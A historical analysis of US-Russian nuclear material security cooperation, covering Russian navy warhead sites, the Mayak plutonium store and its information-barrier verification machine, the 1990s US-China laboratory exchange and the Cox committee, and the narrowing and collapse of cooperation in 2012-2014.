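Some experts think the navy cooperated because thefts of its uranium in the early 1990s had frightened it. Talmadge answers that other sites had suffered thefts at least as serious without becoming as open, and that the navy's fear would not explain why officials outside the navy left the programme alone. This is a good answer when the navy is compared with Minatom. It is weaker when the navy is compared with the 12th Main Directorate, because the known thefts were of uranium rather than warheads, and the directorate had no such embarrassment to make up for. The thefts may well have made the navy ask for help sooner than the directorate would have.

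The programme received less than a tenth of what the United States spent on nuclear material security in Russia between 1996 and 1999, and Talmadge suggests that officials in both capitals thought it too small to fight over. Maerli also thought that a lack of high-level interest had helped at first. But the warhead work brought in much more money, about 40 million dollars a year from 1999, and the navy stayed open. A low profile may have protected the team while it was building trust, but it cannot have been necessary afterwards.

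The navy's political independence is harder to separate from Talmadge's thesis, because she gives it as one reason the scientists kept control. An independent navy could insist on the same four Americans year after year, while Minatom's institutes, which had FSB men among their deputy directors, could not. But independence alone would not have given the Americans access to any site, since an independent navy could also have refused them.

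American officials had another explanation, which Talmadge does not discuss. The Energy Department sent civilian security experts, while the Pentagon sent military personnel. A Russian officer might find it easier to show his fences to a laboratory engineer than to an officer whose service had plans for destroying the site. The Defence Ministry gave this idea some support in 2002, when it asked the Energy Department to help secure sites of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run Russia's land-based missiles, although the Pentagon already planned to help secure them. The rocket forces had no equivalent of the Kurchatov Institute to vouch for the visitors. But by early 2003 the Energy Department had seen only two of their sites, the same number the ministry had shown the Pentagon.

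For the years up to 2003, the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference between the navy and the 12th Main Directorate was due to the civilians, the fixed team or the navy's own wishes, because the navy had all three and the directorate had none. Nobody sent the four laboratory specialists to the directorate, or a team of American officers to the navy.

The events after 2003 show that scientists were not essential. A Russian law, an agreement between the two defence ministries and the presidents' meeting at Bratislava opened warhead stores, and after Bratislava Russia accepted the Pentagon at about as many of the new sites as the Energy Department. This route was much slower than working through scientists. The directorate first held talks with the Pentagon in 1995, but full improvements at its stores could not begin until 2003. The navy first approached the Kurchatov Institute in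 1995 too, and Americans were working at Severomorsk in the spring of 1996.

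## The Mayak plutonium store: checking contents without seeing them

Some of the warheads in the Defence Ministry's stores were waiting to be dismantled. Dismantling a warhead leaves its pit, the shaped plutonium core, and Russia needed somewhere safe to keep this plutonium. The Pentagon agreed to pay for a new building at Mayak but wanted proof of what Russia put inside. Because Russia kept several facts about the plutonium secret, physicists from both countries worked on a machine that could check it without revealing the measurements.

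### A building that cost more and held less

The project grew out of arms control talks in 1991, when Russia appeared to lack storage for material from dismantled warheads. The United States agreed on 5 October 1992 to spend $15 million on a design, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998). GAO reported that American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Pentagon added $75 million for construction in 1993. In 1996 the Pentagon told Congress that it would pay no more than half the total cost, then estimated at about $275 million.

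Russia did not pay its half of the cost. It had set aside about $45 million by 1999, and in April 1998 its officials said they could contribute little more. The Pentagon took over about 90 per cent of the cost and postponed one of the two planned buildings. It now expected to pay up to $413 million for space for 25,000 containers in 2002, instead of $275 million for 50,000 in 1999. Bellona later gave the total price as $412 million and said the United States had paid half, but it probably mistook the American share for the total, because its figure almost matches the Pentagon's $413 million maximum. Rosatom put the American contribution at $397.5 million.

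In May 2002, four months before the planned completion date, Russia ruled that only ten Americans working on the project could be in the region at a time. Engineers had to postpone trips, and completion slipped to December 2003. In July 2002, GAO's auditors toured the whole unfinished store, which was still empty, but Minatom kept them out of the rest of Mayak on that trip. A Russian state commission accepted the building on 10 December 2003.

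### What the Pentagon wanted to confirm

The Pentagon wanted to know that the plutonium stored at Mayak came from dismantled warheads, that Russia would not use it in new ones, and that it was safe from theft. In January 1996 the US Defense Secretary and the Russian atomic energy minister promised "joint accountability and transparency measures", but later that year GAO found they had not agreed how the Pentagon would observe the store's use. Congress then held back the 1998 funding until the two governments signed an agreement that accepted transparency in principle. Detailed talks began in October 1997.

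By February 1999 the negotiators had drafted part of an agreement. Russia would promise not to remove any material, except in an emergency, without first negotiating ways to assure the Americans that the material would not go into weapons. American monitors could visit six times a year and copy data from the sensors that tracked each container. Once a year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random (about 4 per cent of the total), check the container tags against the records and scan one container from each shaft.

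That sample would have exposed cheating on a large scale. If one container in twenty held something other than the declared plutonium, 120 random scans would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing every false one. If only one in a hundred was false, the monitors would miss them all about three times in ten. But the scans would help only if they could identify the contents, and the photographs accepted at other sites could not do that. Russia was also reluctant to say how it planned to guard the building, although preventing theft was one of the reasons for building it.

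Proving that the plutonium came from warheads was much harder. Russian negotiators accepted measurements to show that it was weapons grade and offered written pledges that it came from weapons. They refused to let the Americans measure its shape and said that Russia would reshape every piece before sending it to Mayak. The Americans asked to measure the pieces before the reshaping, but Russia refused because the United States was not paying for anything at the reshaping plant and because of what the visitors might learn there.

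Russian officials said they wanted to keep sensitive information from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had more than a hundred member states without nuclear weapons. This was a reasonable concern even for a government that trusted the United States.

GAO and the Pentagon disagreed about how much the refusal mattered. Pentagon officials said the main purpose was to store the material safely, not to prove its origin. GAO replied that the titles of the agreements since 1992 had described the store as a place for material from dismantled weapons. The Pentagon was right as far as theft was concerned, because plutonium that had never been in a warhead was just as useful to a thief. But the money was also meant to help reduce Russia's arsenal, and Russia could have filled the building with spare weapons-grade plutonium without dismantling any warheads.

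### The secret in the mixture

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Bomb designers want plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 the mixture contains, and plutonium-240 gives off neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too early. The American and Russian specialists counted plutonium as weapons grade if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was no more than 0.1.

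Both governments knew that Russian warheads contained weapons-grade plutonium, but the exact ratio of isotopes was a Russian state secret. Knowing it could help a rival work out how Russia had run its reactors and how much plutonium-240 its warheads could tolerate. A normal measurement would reveal the ratio to two or three decimal places.

One solution was to blend in other plutonium, so that anyone who measured the mixture would learn only its average composition. In a 2000 agreement, each country promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. The agreement's text, in *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.1*, lets each side blend in some other plutonium, partly to protect classified information. The State Department's *Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement 2010 Amendment* (2010) defines the material that reaches the fuel factories as having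 no properties that either country considers secret. Blending suited plutonium that was going to become reactor fuel, but at Mayak it would have removed more of the evidence that the metal came from warheads.

### How the information barrier works

The other solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no answer. MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001), in *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, specified one for Room 358 of the Mayak store. Each measurement would take no more than an hour:

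1. **Loading.** An operator puts a closed container into the measuring chamber. A bar-code reader records which container it is, but has no connection to the equipment behind the barrier.
2. **Measuring.** A gamma-ray detector records a spectrum, the number of rays at each energy. Each isotope emits rays at its own energies, so the spectrum gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 releases them in bursts when its atoms split, so the pattern of arrivals gives the mass of plutonium-240. The same pattern helps to distinguish metal from oxide, a compound of plutonium and oxygen.
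3. **Comparing.** A computer in a sealed, shielded cabinet compares the results with thresholds that both governments have agreed.
4. **Showing.** The yes or no answers leave the cabinet through a filter that blocks every other signal. Green or red lights tell the inspector whether the container passed each test.
5. **Erasing.** The machine deletes the spectrum and every intermediate result. It also does this if the power fails or it detects tampering.

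An example with invented numbers shows how little the inspector learns. Suppose the agreed minimum is four kilograms of plutonium. The gamma-ray detector measures a ratio of 0.06, and the neutron counter measures 240 grams of plutonium-240. The computer divides 240 by 0.06 to get 4,000 grams of plutonium-239. The total of 4,240 grams is above the minimum and the ratio is below the limit of 0.1, so both lights turn green. A container with five kilograms of plutonium at a ratio of 0.09 would produce the same lights.

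The machine needs both detectors because the neutron counter alone could not distinguish four kilograms of weapons-grade metal from about one kilogram of power-reactor plutonium, which has a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.3. Each would contain 240 grams of plutonium-240.

The thresholds also have to stay fixed. An inspector who could reset the ratio threshold and measure the same container again could test whether the ratio was above 0.05, then above 0.075 or 0.025 depending on the result, and halve the uncertainty each time. Ten measurements would determine a ratio between 0 and 0.1 to within about 0.0001, revealing the secret value even though the machine showed only coloured lights.

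### The demonstrations

American scientists first had to persuade the Russians that such a machine was possible. Duncan MacArthur (1999), in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration*, wrote that the planned demonstration had to show that a machine could measure secret components without revealing secrets, and that an inspector could fully check that its results were genuine.

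The scientists demonstrated the machine to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. With the cabinet open and the screens on, they first measured two unclassified samples. One was a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240 for weapons grade, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Then they closed the cabinet and measured the pit of an American nuclear weapon. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the machine confirmed the pit's declared weapons-grade characteristics without releasing classified information.

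The scientists then tested whether the machine behaved differently with the cabinet closed. The Russians chose the oxide, one of the two open samples, and the scientists measured it again in the closed mode to see whether the lights matched the earlier result. Finally, they showed that the machine shut down when anybody tried to get past the barrier.

The Americans used a mass threshold of 500 grams because it was already public that every American pit containing plutonium had at least that much. A threshold closer to the real mass would have made a better test but also revealed more.

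This was good evidence that information barriers could work, at least for one American pit in an American laboratory. The Americans had built the machine and owned the secret, so they had little reason to fear a leak, and the Russian visitors acted as the inspectors. At Mayak the secret would be Russian, and Russia would have to trust a design from an American weapons laboratory. American engineers tried a similar device at the Pantex warhead plant in 1999. According to Seager (2007), *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, developed it to check warheads under a proposed arms control treaty.

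The two countries also worked with the IAEA on the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) describes its aim as letting the agency check secret forms of plutonium and monitor them indefinitely. The IAEA's ordinary inspections were designed for peaceful material. Shea reports that after 98 joint events in six years, the participants had made substantial progress on the technology and the legal arrangements. A prototype had run at Los Alamos in June 1999. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) has authors from two American weapons laboratories, the IAEA and two Russian institutes, including the weapons institute at Sarov.

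After the machine's test, the Initiative planned for inspectors to seal and monitor the plutonium and test it again at a conversion plant, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, an account from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The owner would then turn the plutonium into an unclassified form out of the inspectors' sight, and they could measure the final product normally.

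The machines asked different questions:

| Question | Trilateral Initiative | Los Alamos, August 2000 | Planned for Mayak, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there plutonium? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it weapons grade? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is there enough of it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it metal rather than oxide? | no | yes | yes |
| Is its shape symmetrical? | no | yes | no |
| Did it exist before 1997? | no | yes | no |

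The American design of 2001 for Mayak did not measure the plutonium's shape or age, which would have revealed the most about its history. A symmetrical piece is more likely to be a pit, and its age would show that Russia had not made it recently. Russian negotiators had refused to allow shape measurements. Even if the machine had worked perfectly, it would have proved that a container held enough weapons-grade metal, but not that the metal came from a warhead.

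### Who could trust the machine

*The Attribute Measurement Technique* (MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, 2010), a paper by scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov, describes two demands that seem to contradict each other. The machine must release no secret information, and the inspector must have confidence in the result. Engineers hide nearly everything the machine does to protect the plutonium owner's secrets, but this also hides any cheating from the inspector.

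Russia could suspect that an American-supplied machine hid a memory chip or transmitter, and the Americans could suspect that a Russian-supplied one hid a switch that turned the lights green. According to VCDNP, the Trilateral Initiative did not resolve this problem of checking the instruments.

Under the 2001 plan for Mayak, Los Alamos and another American laboratory wrote the specification, and a Russian contractor would build two identical machines. After the factory tests, the American buyers would choose one at random for Mayak and send the other to Los Alamos, where scientists could test it independently.

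Random choice makes rigging risky because a contractor who rigged one of the two machines would have an even chance of sending that one to Los Alamos, where the experts were best able to find the fault. A contractor who rigged both would be certain to send a rigged one. The experts could still miss the fault, because a few lines of code or one altered chip might be enough to rig a machine. The specification therefore required the contractor to hand over the source code for its own software, X-rays, and detailed photographs of the electronics. It also asked for simple circuits that an inspector could trace by eye, and for parts that either side could swap at random.

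Commercial parts are harder for either government to rig in advance, and they make a machine easier to build. But they also contain functions the machine doesn't need, and American scientists who later built a system mainly from commercial parts found it harder to check.

Measuring known samples on the day also helps, provided the machine can't detect that it is being tested. A machine that gave true readings only with its cabinet open would have passed the first part of the Los Alamos demonstration, which is why the closed measurement of the oxide mattered. Keeping the bar-code reader separate served a similar purpose, since a rigged machine could not look up which containers to pass.

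These remedies were strongest before the machine first measured secret plutonium. After that, Russia would have had good reason not to let the Americans take it away and open it, because it might still hold traces of the data. The twin at Los Alamos could show only how the machine had been built. During the original's years in a Russian building, the Americans would have depended on seals, joint access rules and repeated tests with known samples.

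### What happened at Mayak

Russia began loading the store on 11 July 2006. It is unclear what, if anything, the Americans had obtained in return. In March 2003 GAO reported that the two sides still had no agreement on confirming the plutonium's origin. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* says that the governments had resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability before the loading began, but doesn't say how. Analysts who followed the project at the time could not tell whether the two sides had reached an agreement or the Americans had given up. There is no good evidence that an information barrier ever entered routine use at Mayak, and one probably did not.

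The main obstacle was the lack of agreement between the two governments on what to measure, rather than the engineering. Russian and American scientists kept working and demonstrated a prototype from the trilateral work in 2009, but no machine could be installed without that agreement. By 2003 the Americans had little left to bargain with. The Pentagon had committed $349 million to the store by October 2002 without settling the question of the plutonium's origin. Congress had asked only for an agreement that accepted transparency in principle, and had attached that condition to a single year's money. The Pentagon had also considered paying to prepare and transport the plutonium, which would have cost $223 million for the first 50 tonnes, and intended to insist on measurements of origin in return. That offer might have given it more influence, because Russia had not yet done that work.

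Opposition inside Russia made an open agreement harder. *Excess plutonium problems* (2005) reports that members of the Russian parliament called the site vulnerable to attack. Local people protested against a supposed plan to bring 20,000 containers of American plutonium to Mayak. Rumours that the United States was taking control of Russia's nuclear forces had driven most agreements about the store out of public view. The plutonium was in fact Russian, but a minister who let Americans measure it would still have had to answer the protesters.

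Russia also reduced the amount of plutonium it would store, with Alexander Rumyantsev, who headed its atomic energy ministry and then Rosatom, writing in a letter that he would cut the planned 50 tonnes. According to Bellona, he reasoned that the smaller amount, together with nine tonnes left over from the plutonium production reactors, would meet Russia's promise to dispose of 34 tonnes. That implies 25 tonnes for the store, and NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) gives that figure for what is there. This would be enough for about 3,100 bombs at eight kilograms each, and is half the amount the Pentagon had paid to house.

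NTI says this plutonium is in pits, although Russian negotiators had said in the 1990s that they would reshape every piece before storing it. Measuring the shape of the pieces could have shown whether they did. Russia has promised not to use the plutonium in weapons, but it has since withdrawn from the disposal agreement that covered it. The American Nuclear Society's *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* lists Russia's reasons, which include American sanctions, support for Ukraine and a change in the American disposal method.

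The Energy Department had more success at another Mayak store, which held both uranium and plutonium. The department's nuclear security agency announced that it had finished improving security there after about a decade of work with the Russians (NNSA 2008). The project aimed to protect the material from theft and did not require proof that any of it had come from a warhead.

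## American fears of foreign visitors, and the end of laboratory exchange with China

Russia barred Americans from any part of Mayak whose equivalent at Hanford was closed to Russians. According to Talmadge, this rule was never relaxed in the 1990s through assurances like those agreed for the weapons institutes. It treated the two countries equally but did little to protect the plutonium. Americans wanted to enter Mayak's buildings to improve security, while Russians had no such work to do at Hanford, so American secrecy at Hanford limited the security improvements that could be made at Mayak.

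Russians visited the American weapons laboratories in large numbers. Government Executive (1997), citing a GAO audit, reported 2,237 visitors from Russia to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia between 1994 and 1996. The laboratories kept classified work inside fenced areas that only people with a security clearance and a specific need could enter. Unclassified work took place in the surrounding areas, where visitors wore badges and might need an escort. Beyond these were cafeterias and lecture halls open to anyone. Russian physicists could therefore work with American colleagues without entering the classified areas.

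### Unchecked visitors

American auditors worried about who the visitors were as well as what they saw. In 1988 GAO found that the Energy Department generally did not follow its own rules requiring background checks on visitors from countries it considered sensitive. Of the 181 visitors from communist countries whose cases GAO reviewed, 176 needed a check. The department never obtained background information for 119 of them and finished only six checks before the visit.

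GAO returned to the subject in 1997. The laboratories were still checking only about one in six visitors from sensitive countries.

| Visitors, 1994–96 | Number | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,237 | 451 | 20% |
| China | 1,464 | 199 | 14% |
| Other sensitive countries | 1,771 | 242 | 14% |
| All | 5,472 | 892 | 16% |

Two of the three laboratories checked only 5 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Report Is Critical of Security at A-Weapons Labs* (1997), so the third must have checked far more. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998), a statement to Congress, adds that people suspected of intelligence connections had entered the laboratories without anyone there knowing of the suspicion.

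A check meant searching CIA and FBI records for signs of crime or espionage. It would have warned the laboratories about those visitors, but not about an intelligence officer whom neither agency had noticed. The figures show that the hosts were careless, but not that an unchecked visitor stole anything. After each foreign delegation left Sarov, the FSB went over the delegation's questions, whereas the American laboratories often had not looked up their guests' names.

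GAO gave its 1998 statement to a House committee, led by the California Republican Christopher Cox, that was investigating China. The committee's final report would lead to the end of a small exchange between the same three laboratories and China's weapons designers.

### An exchange in which each side paid its own way

The laboratory exchange with China is the closest precedent for security cooperation between the two states that now lead in AI. It began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to put its weapons laboratories in touch with their Chinese counterparts, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia. In January 1995 the directors of the American laboratories proposed joint work to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear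 weapons, and the academy accepted.

The Americans worried because Chinese officials had described their system for controlling nuclear material as similar to the Soviet one. Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, cites estimates that China held 2 to 6 tonnes of plutonium and 15 to 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. China protected this stock mainly with guards and gates, and relied on its workers' loyalty to prevent insider theft. Its regulations were close to international standards, but Busch found enforcement lax. A political or economic crisis might therefore weaken Chinese nuclear security, as the Soviet collapse had weakened Russia's.

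Chinese officials did not share this worry. They considered their country stable and their methods adequate, and they found it hard to justify the cost of Western equipment. They also had no American aid to gain, because each side paid its own costs. At its peak, the American budget paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory.

The scientists began with workshops and a two-week course near Beijing in 1997 on designing physical protection. Their main project was a model security system, opened in July 1998 in a vault-type room at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre about 45 kilometres from the capital. China supplied the building, the fence, the nuclear material and instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied most of the rest, including motion detectors, readers that identify people by hand shape, radiation detectors for the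 door, and a bar-code inventory. The two sides also published a handbook in English and Chinese.

The model showed Chinese officials how such a system works but protected only one room. Late in 1998 the joint steering committee decided that the next step would be to use one of the model's techniques at a Chinese fuel plant. This would have been the first use of the exchange's methods at a working plant.

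Both sides withheld information. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining in both countries, so that analysts would not mistake mining for nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, declined because it feared revealing information that others could use to work out how powerful past tests had been. The fear was reasonable, because anyone who knows how the ground in a region carries the shock of a known explosion can better estimate the size of an unknown one.

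At the American laboratories, Chinese guests could enter the fenced areas where classified work was done only for courtesy calls at a director's office. American delegations to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and booked their own hotels. Even members who knew Chinese spoke only English. Counterintelligence officers briefed the delegations before they left and questioned them when they returned.

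The Americans still learned a good deal. Prindle wrote that the exchange had produced "important and unique understanding" of China's nuclear complex. One of her colleagues was studying the complex's key facilities, partly to identify sites for future security work. The US embassy valued a 1997 workshop on export controls because it offered the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear enterprises. Prindle published all this in an open journal, where Chinese counterintelligence officers could read it.

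### The Cox committee's charges

The House set up the Cox committee after allegations about American satellites launched on Chinese rockets (Spratt, a committee member, in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*). In October 1998 the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It finished a classified report by January 1999 and published a version on 25 May. It concluded that China had stolen classified information on the neutron bomb and seven American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced, and that the thefts had saved China years of work.

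The committee's best evidence was an official Chinese document, marked secret, that contained design information on the W-88. A visitor gave it to the CIA outside China in 1995. American analysts agreed that the information came from US warhead designs, and the CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the visitor. The document showed that China had American secrets, but it did not establish who had supplied them. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Cox Report*, the Chinese-born nuclear policy scholar Hui Zhang wrote in 2025 that nobody has explained why the visitor came.

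The committee also said that senior managers of the Chinese academy had used laboratory exchange visits to collect intelligence, and that informal contact around the official meetings helped China choose which scientists to approach. In its most concrete example, an American scientist was lecturing in China during a laboratory exchange when his hosts pressed him for the solution to a weapons problem. Instead of refusing, he offered an analogy, and saw at once that they had understood it. The committee gave no date, so this may have happened in the looser contacts of the 1980s rather than in the programme that began in 1995. Either way, the exchange carried a real risk that fences and visitor badges would not have prevented.

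Physicists and laboratory staff disputed much of the rest. They objected that the committee listed thefts without saying how much of the information was already public or how much the Chinese had worked out for themselves. The American intelligence agencies had been more cautious than the committee. They did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and they could not separate what it had learned by spying from what it had learned from published papers, conferences and its own research. China had signed the test ban treaty in 1996, and critics doubted that it would deploy a warhead built from stolen designs without testing it. The committee also made at least one clear mistake. It wrote that the United States had never deployed a neutron weapon, but the country had fielded one on a short-range missile.

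Some of the doubts came from inside the committee, although its members had approved the report unanimously. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) quotes John Spratt, a Democratic member, as saying "it is a reach" to claim that the stolen secrets put Chinese design information on a par with America's.

The Chinese government published a detailed rebuttal in July 1999, saying that China had developed the neutron bomb itself. Outsiders could not settle the question because China did not open its design records and the United States kept most of its evidence classified.

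The search for the W-88 leak could cast suspicion on people who had done nothing except meet foreigners. Energy Department investigators compared the staff who had worked on the warhead with those who had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. Their suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist who had hosted Chinese visitors. The FBI's espionage case against him later collapsed and he left jail in 2000, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Like the FSB officers who studied Edmond Pope's meetings, the American investigators believed a theft had occurred and looked for people with the right contacts. Any scientist who joined an approved exchange acquired such contacts. The organisers of the China programme had listed espionage accusations against participants among its risks.

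### Who withdrew

American politics caused the break, but the first cancellations came from China. In February 1999, when the committee's allegations were circulating but not yet published, the Northwest Institute told the Americans that joint work on verifying the test ban would have to wait. The institute near Beijing postponed a visit by Energy Department officials. Sha Zukang, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, cancelled a trip to a meeting at Sandia because the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

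Congress then made it harder to resume the exchange. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries* applies to the three weapons laboratories and uses the Energy Department's list of sensitive countries as it stood on 1 January 1999. The law now required the checks that the laboratories had neglected for a decade. The committee had also recommended that the inspectors general of five agencies examine the risks of scientific exchange with China, according to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The security exchange had already stopped when this advice became public.

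Busch reports that investigators cleared the programme of any part in the espionage affair, though his source is an unnamed laboratory official. In late 2002 the programme still had no authorisation to resume. He thought restarting it would require overcoming Chinese suspicion that the Americans only wanted information about China's nuclear programme. China would also need reassurance that cooperation would not set off another spy scandal, but no American official could promise how Congress or the press would react.

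### A civilian restart

Practical work resumed in 2005, when the Energy Department and Chinese civilian agencies held another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. They assessed physical protection at two facilities there and built a test field for outdoor sensors. TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005) put the cost at $6 million and reported that the two countries had no military nuclear relationship. Linton Brooks, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, told reporters that to his knowledge it was the first demonstration of its kind in China. He may have meant its wider scope, since the 1998 model was at the same institute.

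The weapons laboratories' exchange did not resume with it. In 2014 Nextgov reported that Hui Zhang was calling for the exchanges of 1995–98 to resume, beginning with "less sensitive activities". Busch had suggested a similar sequence twelve years earlier, but had pointed out its weakness, that China probably kept most of its weapons-usable material at military sites. The Americans had followed the same sequence in Russia, but there they also worked inside the weapons complex from 1994.

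Fear of foreign visitors alone does not explain why the China exchange ended while the Russian programme continued, since the auditors had counted more unchecked visitors from Russia than from China. In Russia, the FSB and Minatom refused entry to particular buildings while work continued elsewhere, and Congress gave the programme more money after 1999. The China exchange had only a handful of projects, all dependent on the same few institutes, and it stopped completely within months.

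The difference was probably that both sides had more to lose by stopping the work in Russia. Americans had seen stolen Russian uranium turn up in Prague, and Russian sites depended on American contracts. In China, theft was only a predicted danger, and Chinese officials did not believe the prediction. Because each country paid its own costs, the exchange with China avoided the quarrels over audits and inspections that troubled the work in Russia, but no Chinese plant director lost a contract when the visits ended.

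## How the cooperation ended, 2012–2014, and what remained

In Russia, unlike in China, dozens of sites relied on American contracts, which depended on an agreement that the two governments had to renew every seven years. They renewed it in 1999 and 2006, but in October 2012 Russia said it would not renew it again on the old terms.

### What Russia had signed in 1992

The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement") dates from 17 June 1992. It is usually called the umbrella agreement because it set the rules for later agreements on particular projects.

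The agreement gave American officials the right to examine how Russia used anything they supplied, "if possible" at the site, and to inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended. Americans paid no Russian tax on the work and could bring in equipment without a licence, customs duty or inspection. US government employees had the same immunity as an embassy's administrative staff. Russia promised not to sue the United States or its contractors for damage to Russian property or for the death or injury of Russian staff, and it took responsibility for claims by third parties. Russia's promises on liability, immunity and tax would stay in force even if the agreement ended.

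The Americans had practical reasons for these terms. Energy Department officials told GAO that their staff needed the legal protection to work in Russia, and a construction firm might well have refused to work near nuclear weapons if a Russian court could make it pay for an accident. American law required checks on how the money was spent, and theft was a real danger. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth 2015) reports that the commander of a Russian warhead storage site lost his post in 2010, and that one reported accusation was that he had stolen American money meant for security.

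Evgeny Buzhinsky, who had worked at the Russian Defence Ministry, wrote in a study from Moscow's PIR Center, Aben, Blashchanitsa and colleagues' *Prospects for International Cooperation in WMD Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security* (2014), that Russian leaders had resented the Americans' privileges from the start. He thought the liability clause was the worst because it protected American contractors even if they caused an accident deliberately. The text makes no exception for deliberate harm, though a lawyer could have argued that sabotage was not an activity under the agreement. Russia repeatedly asked for a change, and the United States refused at every extension.

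Russian officials also complained about where the money went. American sources put total aid at about $9 billion, but Russian agencies said that only $4.5 billion had reached Russia and that the rest had paid for American subcontractors and administration.

The audits worried Defence Ministry officials most. Some of them said that without the programme the United States would never have learned so much about the Northern Fleet and the warhead stores. Buzhinsky thought they exaggerated, because American inspectors saw only the perimeters. That was broadly true of the warhead sites, but Roth reports that Americans had entered most of the buildings at the sites that held uranium and plutonium. Dmitry Kovchegin, a Russian consultant who wrote the study's chapter on the materials protection programme, identified a second risk in the regular contact between American specialists and Russians who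 knew secrets. Photographs could replace a visit but would not remove this risk, because the two teams still had to talk to each other.

The ban on customs inspections may also have added to the suspicion that American shipments hid spy equipment, since customs officers could not open the crates to check.

### The refusal of October 2012

Senator Lugar visited Moscow in August 2012 to argue for another extension of the agreement. On 10 October the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia would refuse. According to a summary by TASS, the Russian state news agency, a Foreign Ministry source in the report called the agreement discriminatory and said it ignored how much Russia had changed since the 1990s. The report gave a second reason, that the United States was learning too much about Russia's weapons through the programme.

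The ministry then said publicly that cooperation needed "a different and more modern legal framework". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov explained that Russia's "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger" and that it wanted "peer-to-peer collaboration" (von Twickel 2012, *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near*). Lugar replied that in August the Russians had spoken only of amending the programme, not ending it.

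Not everyone in the Russian government wanted to end the cooperation. A Defence Ministry source told Kommersant that the state arms programme had no money to replace the American funds. Alexander Khramchikhin, a Russian military analyst, dismissed the worry about visits, saying that "real secrets are divulged only by treason or stupidity."

### The narrower agreement of 2013

In December 2012 President Obama offered to update the agreement. The two governments signed its replacement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old one expired. They attached it to a 2003 agreement under which several countries helped Russia with nuclear waste and spent fuel.

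The new terms addressed several of the Russian complaints. Americans kept their immunity from liability unless Russia believed they had caused an accident on purpose. Inside Defense (2013) reported that the two governments would then consult for up to 90 days, and that the accused would lose immunity if the governments could not agree. Where Russian law restricted entry, the two sides would work out procedures that did not require an American visit.

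The access clause, which Buzhinsky presented as a major concession by Washington, was less new than he suggested. An earlier agreement between the two countries, reprinted in the National Academies' *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), contains almost the same words, and the Americans had accepted assurances on such terms in 1999. The main change was in which Russian agencies took part. The new agreement covered Rosatom, the civilian nuclear regulator and the customs service but left out the Defence Ministry, which ended American work on warhead storage and transport. It also left out work on chemical and biological weapons.

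Bellona quoted Kenneth Luongo, the former Energy Department adviser who had criticised the 2002 halt, as calling the result "a continuation of a program in a very truncated form". Work on nuclear material could continue at civilian sites and in the weapons complex, although Roth says Russian agencies took many months to move it to the new agreement.

### The break of 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The American government then stopped nearly all cooperation with Russia except work that served American interests, including nuclear security and arms control. It suspended a joint working group on nuclear energy and security and told Russia that it was also suspending nuclear energy cooperation. Roth reports that in May the Energy Department barred Russian scientists from doing research in its laboratories and American scientists from doing research in Russian ones. Congressional committees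 began drafting bans on spending in Russia.

In October 2014 Russia told Washington it would no longer take part in the American-led summits on nuclear security. Late that month Frank Klotz, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, said Russia was reviewing whether to continue the cooperation beyond 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2014).

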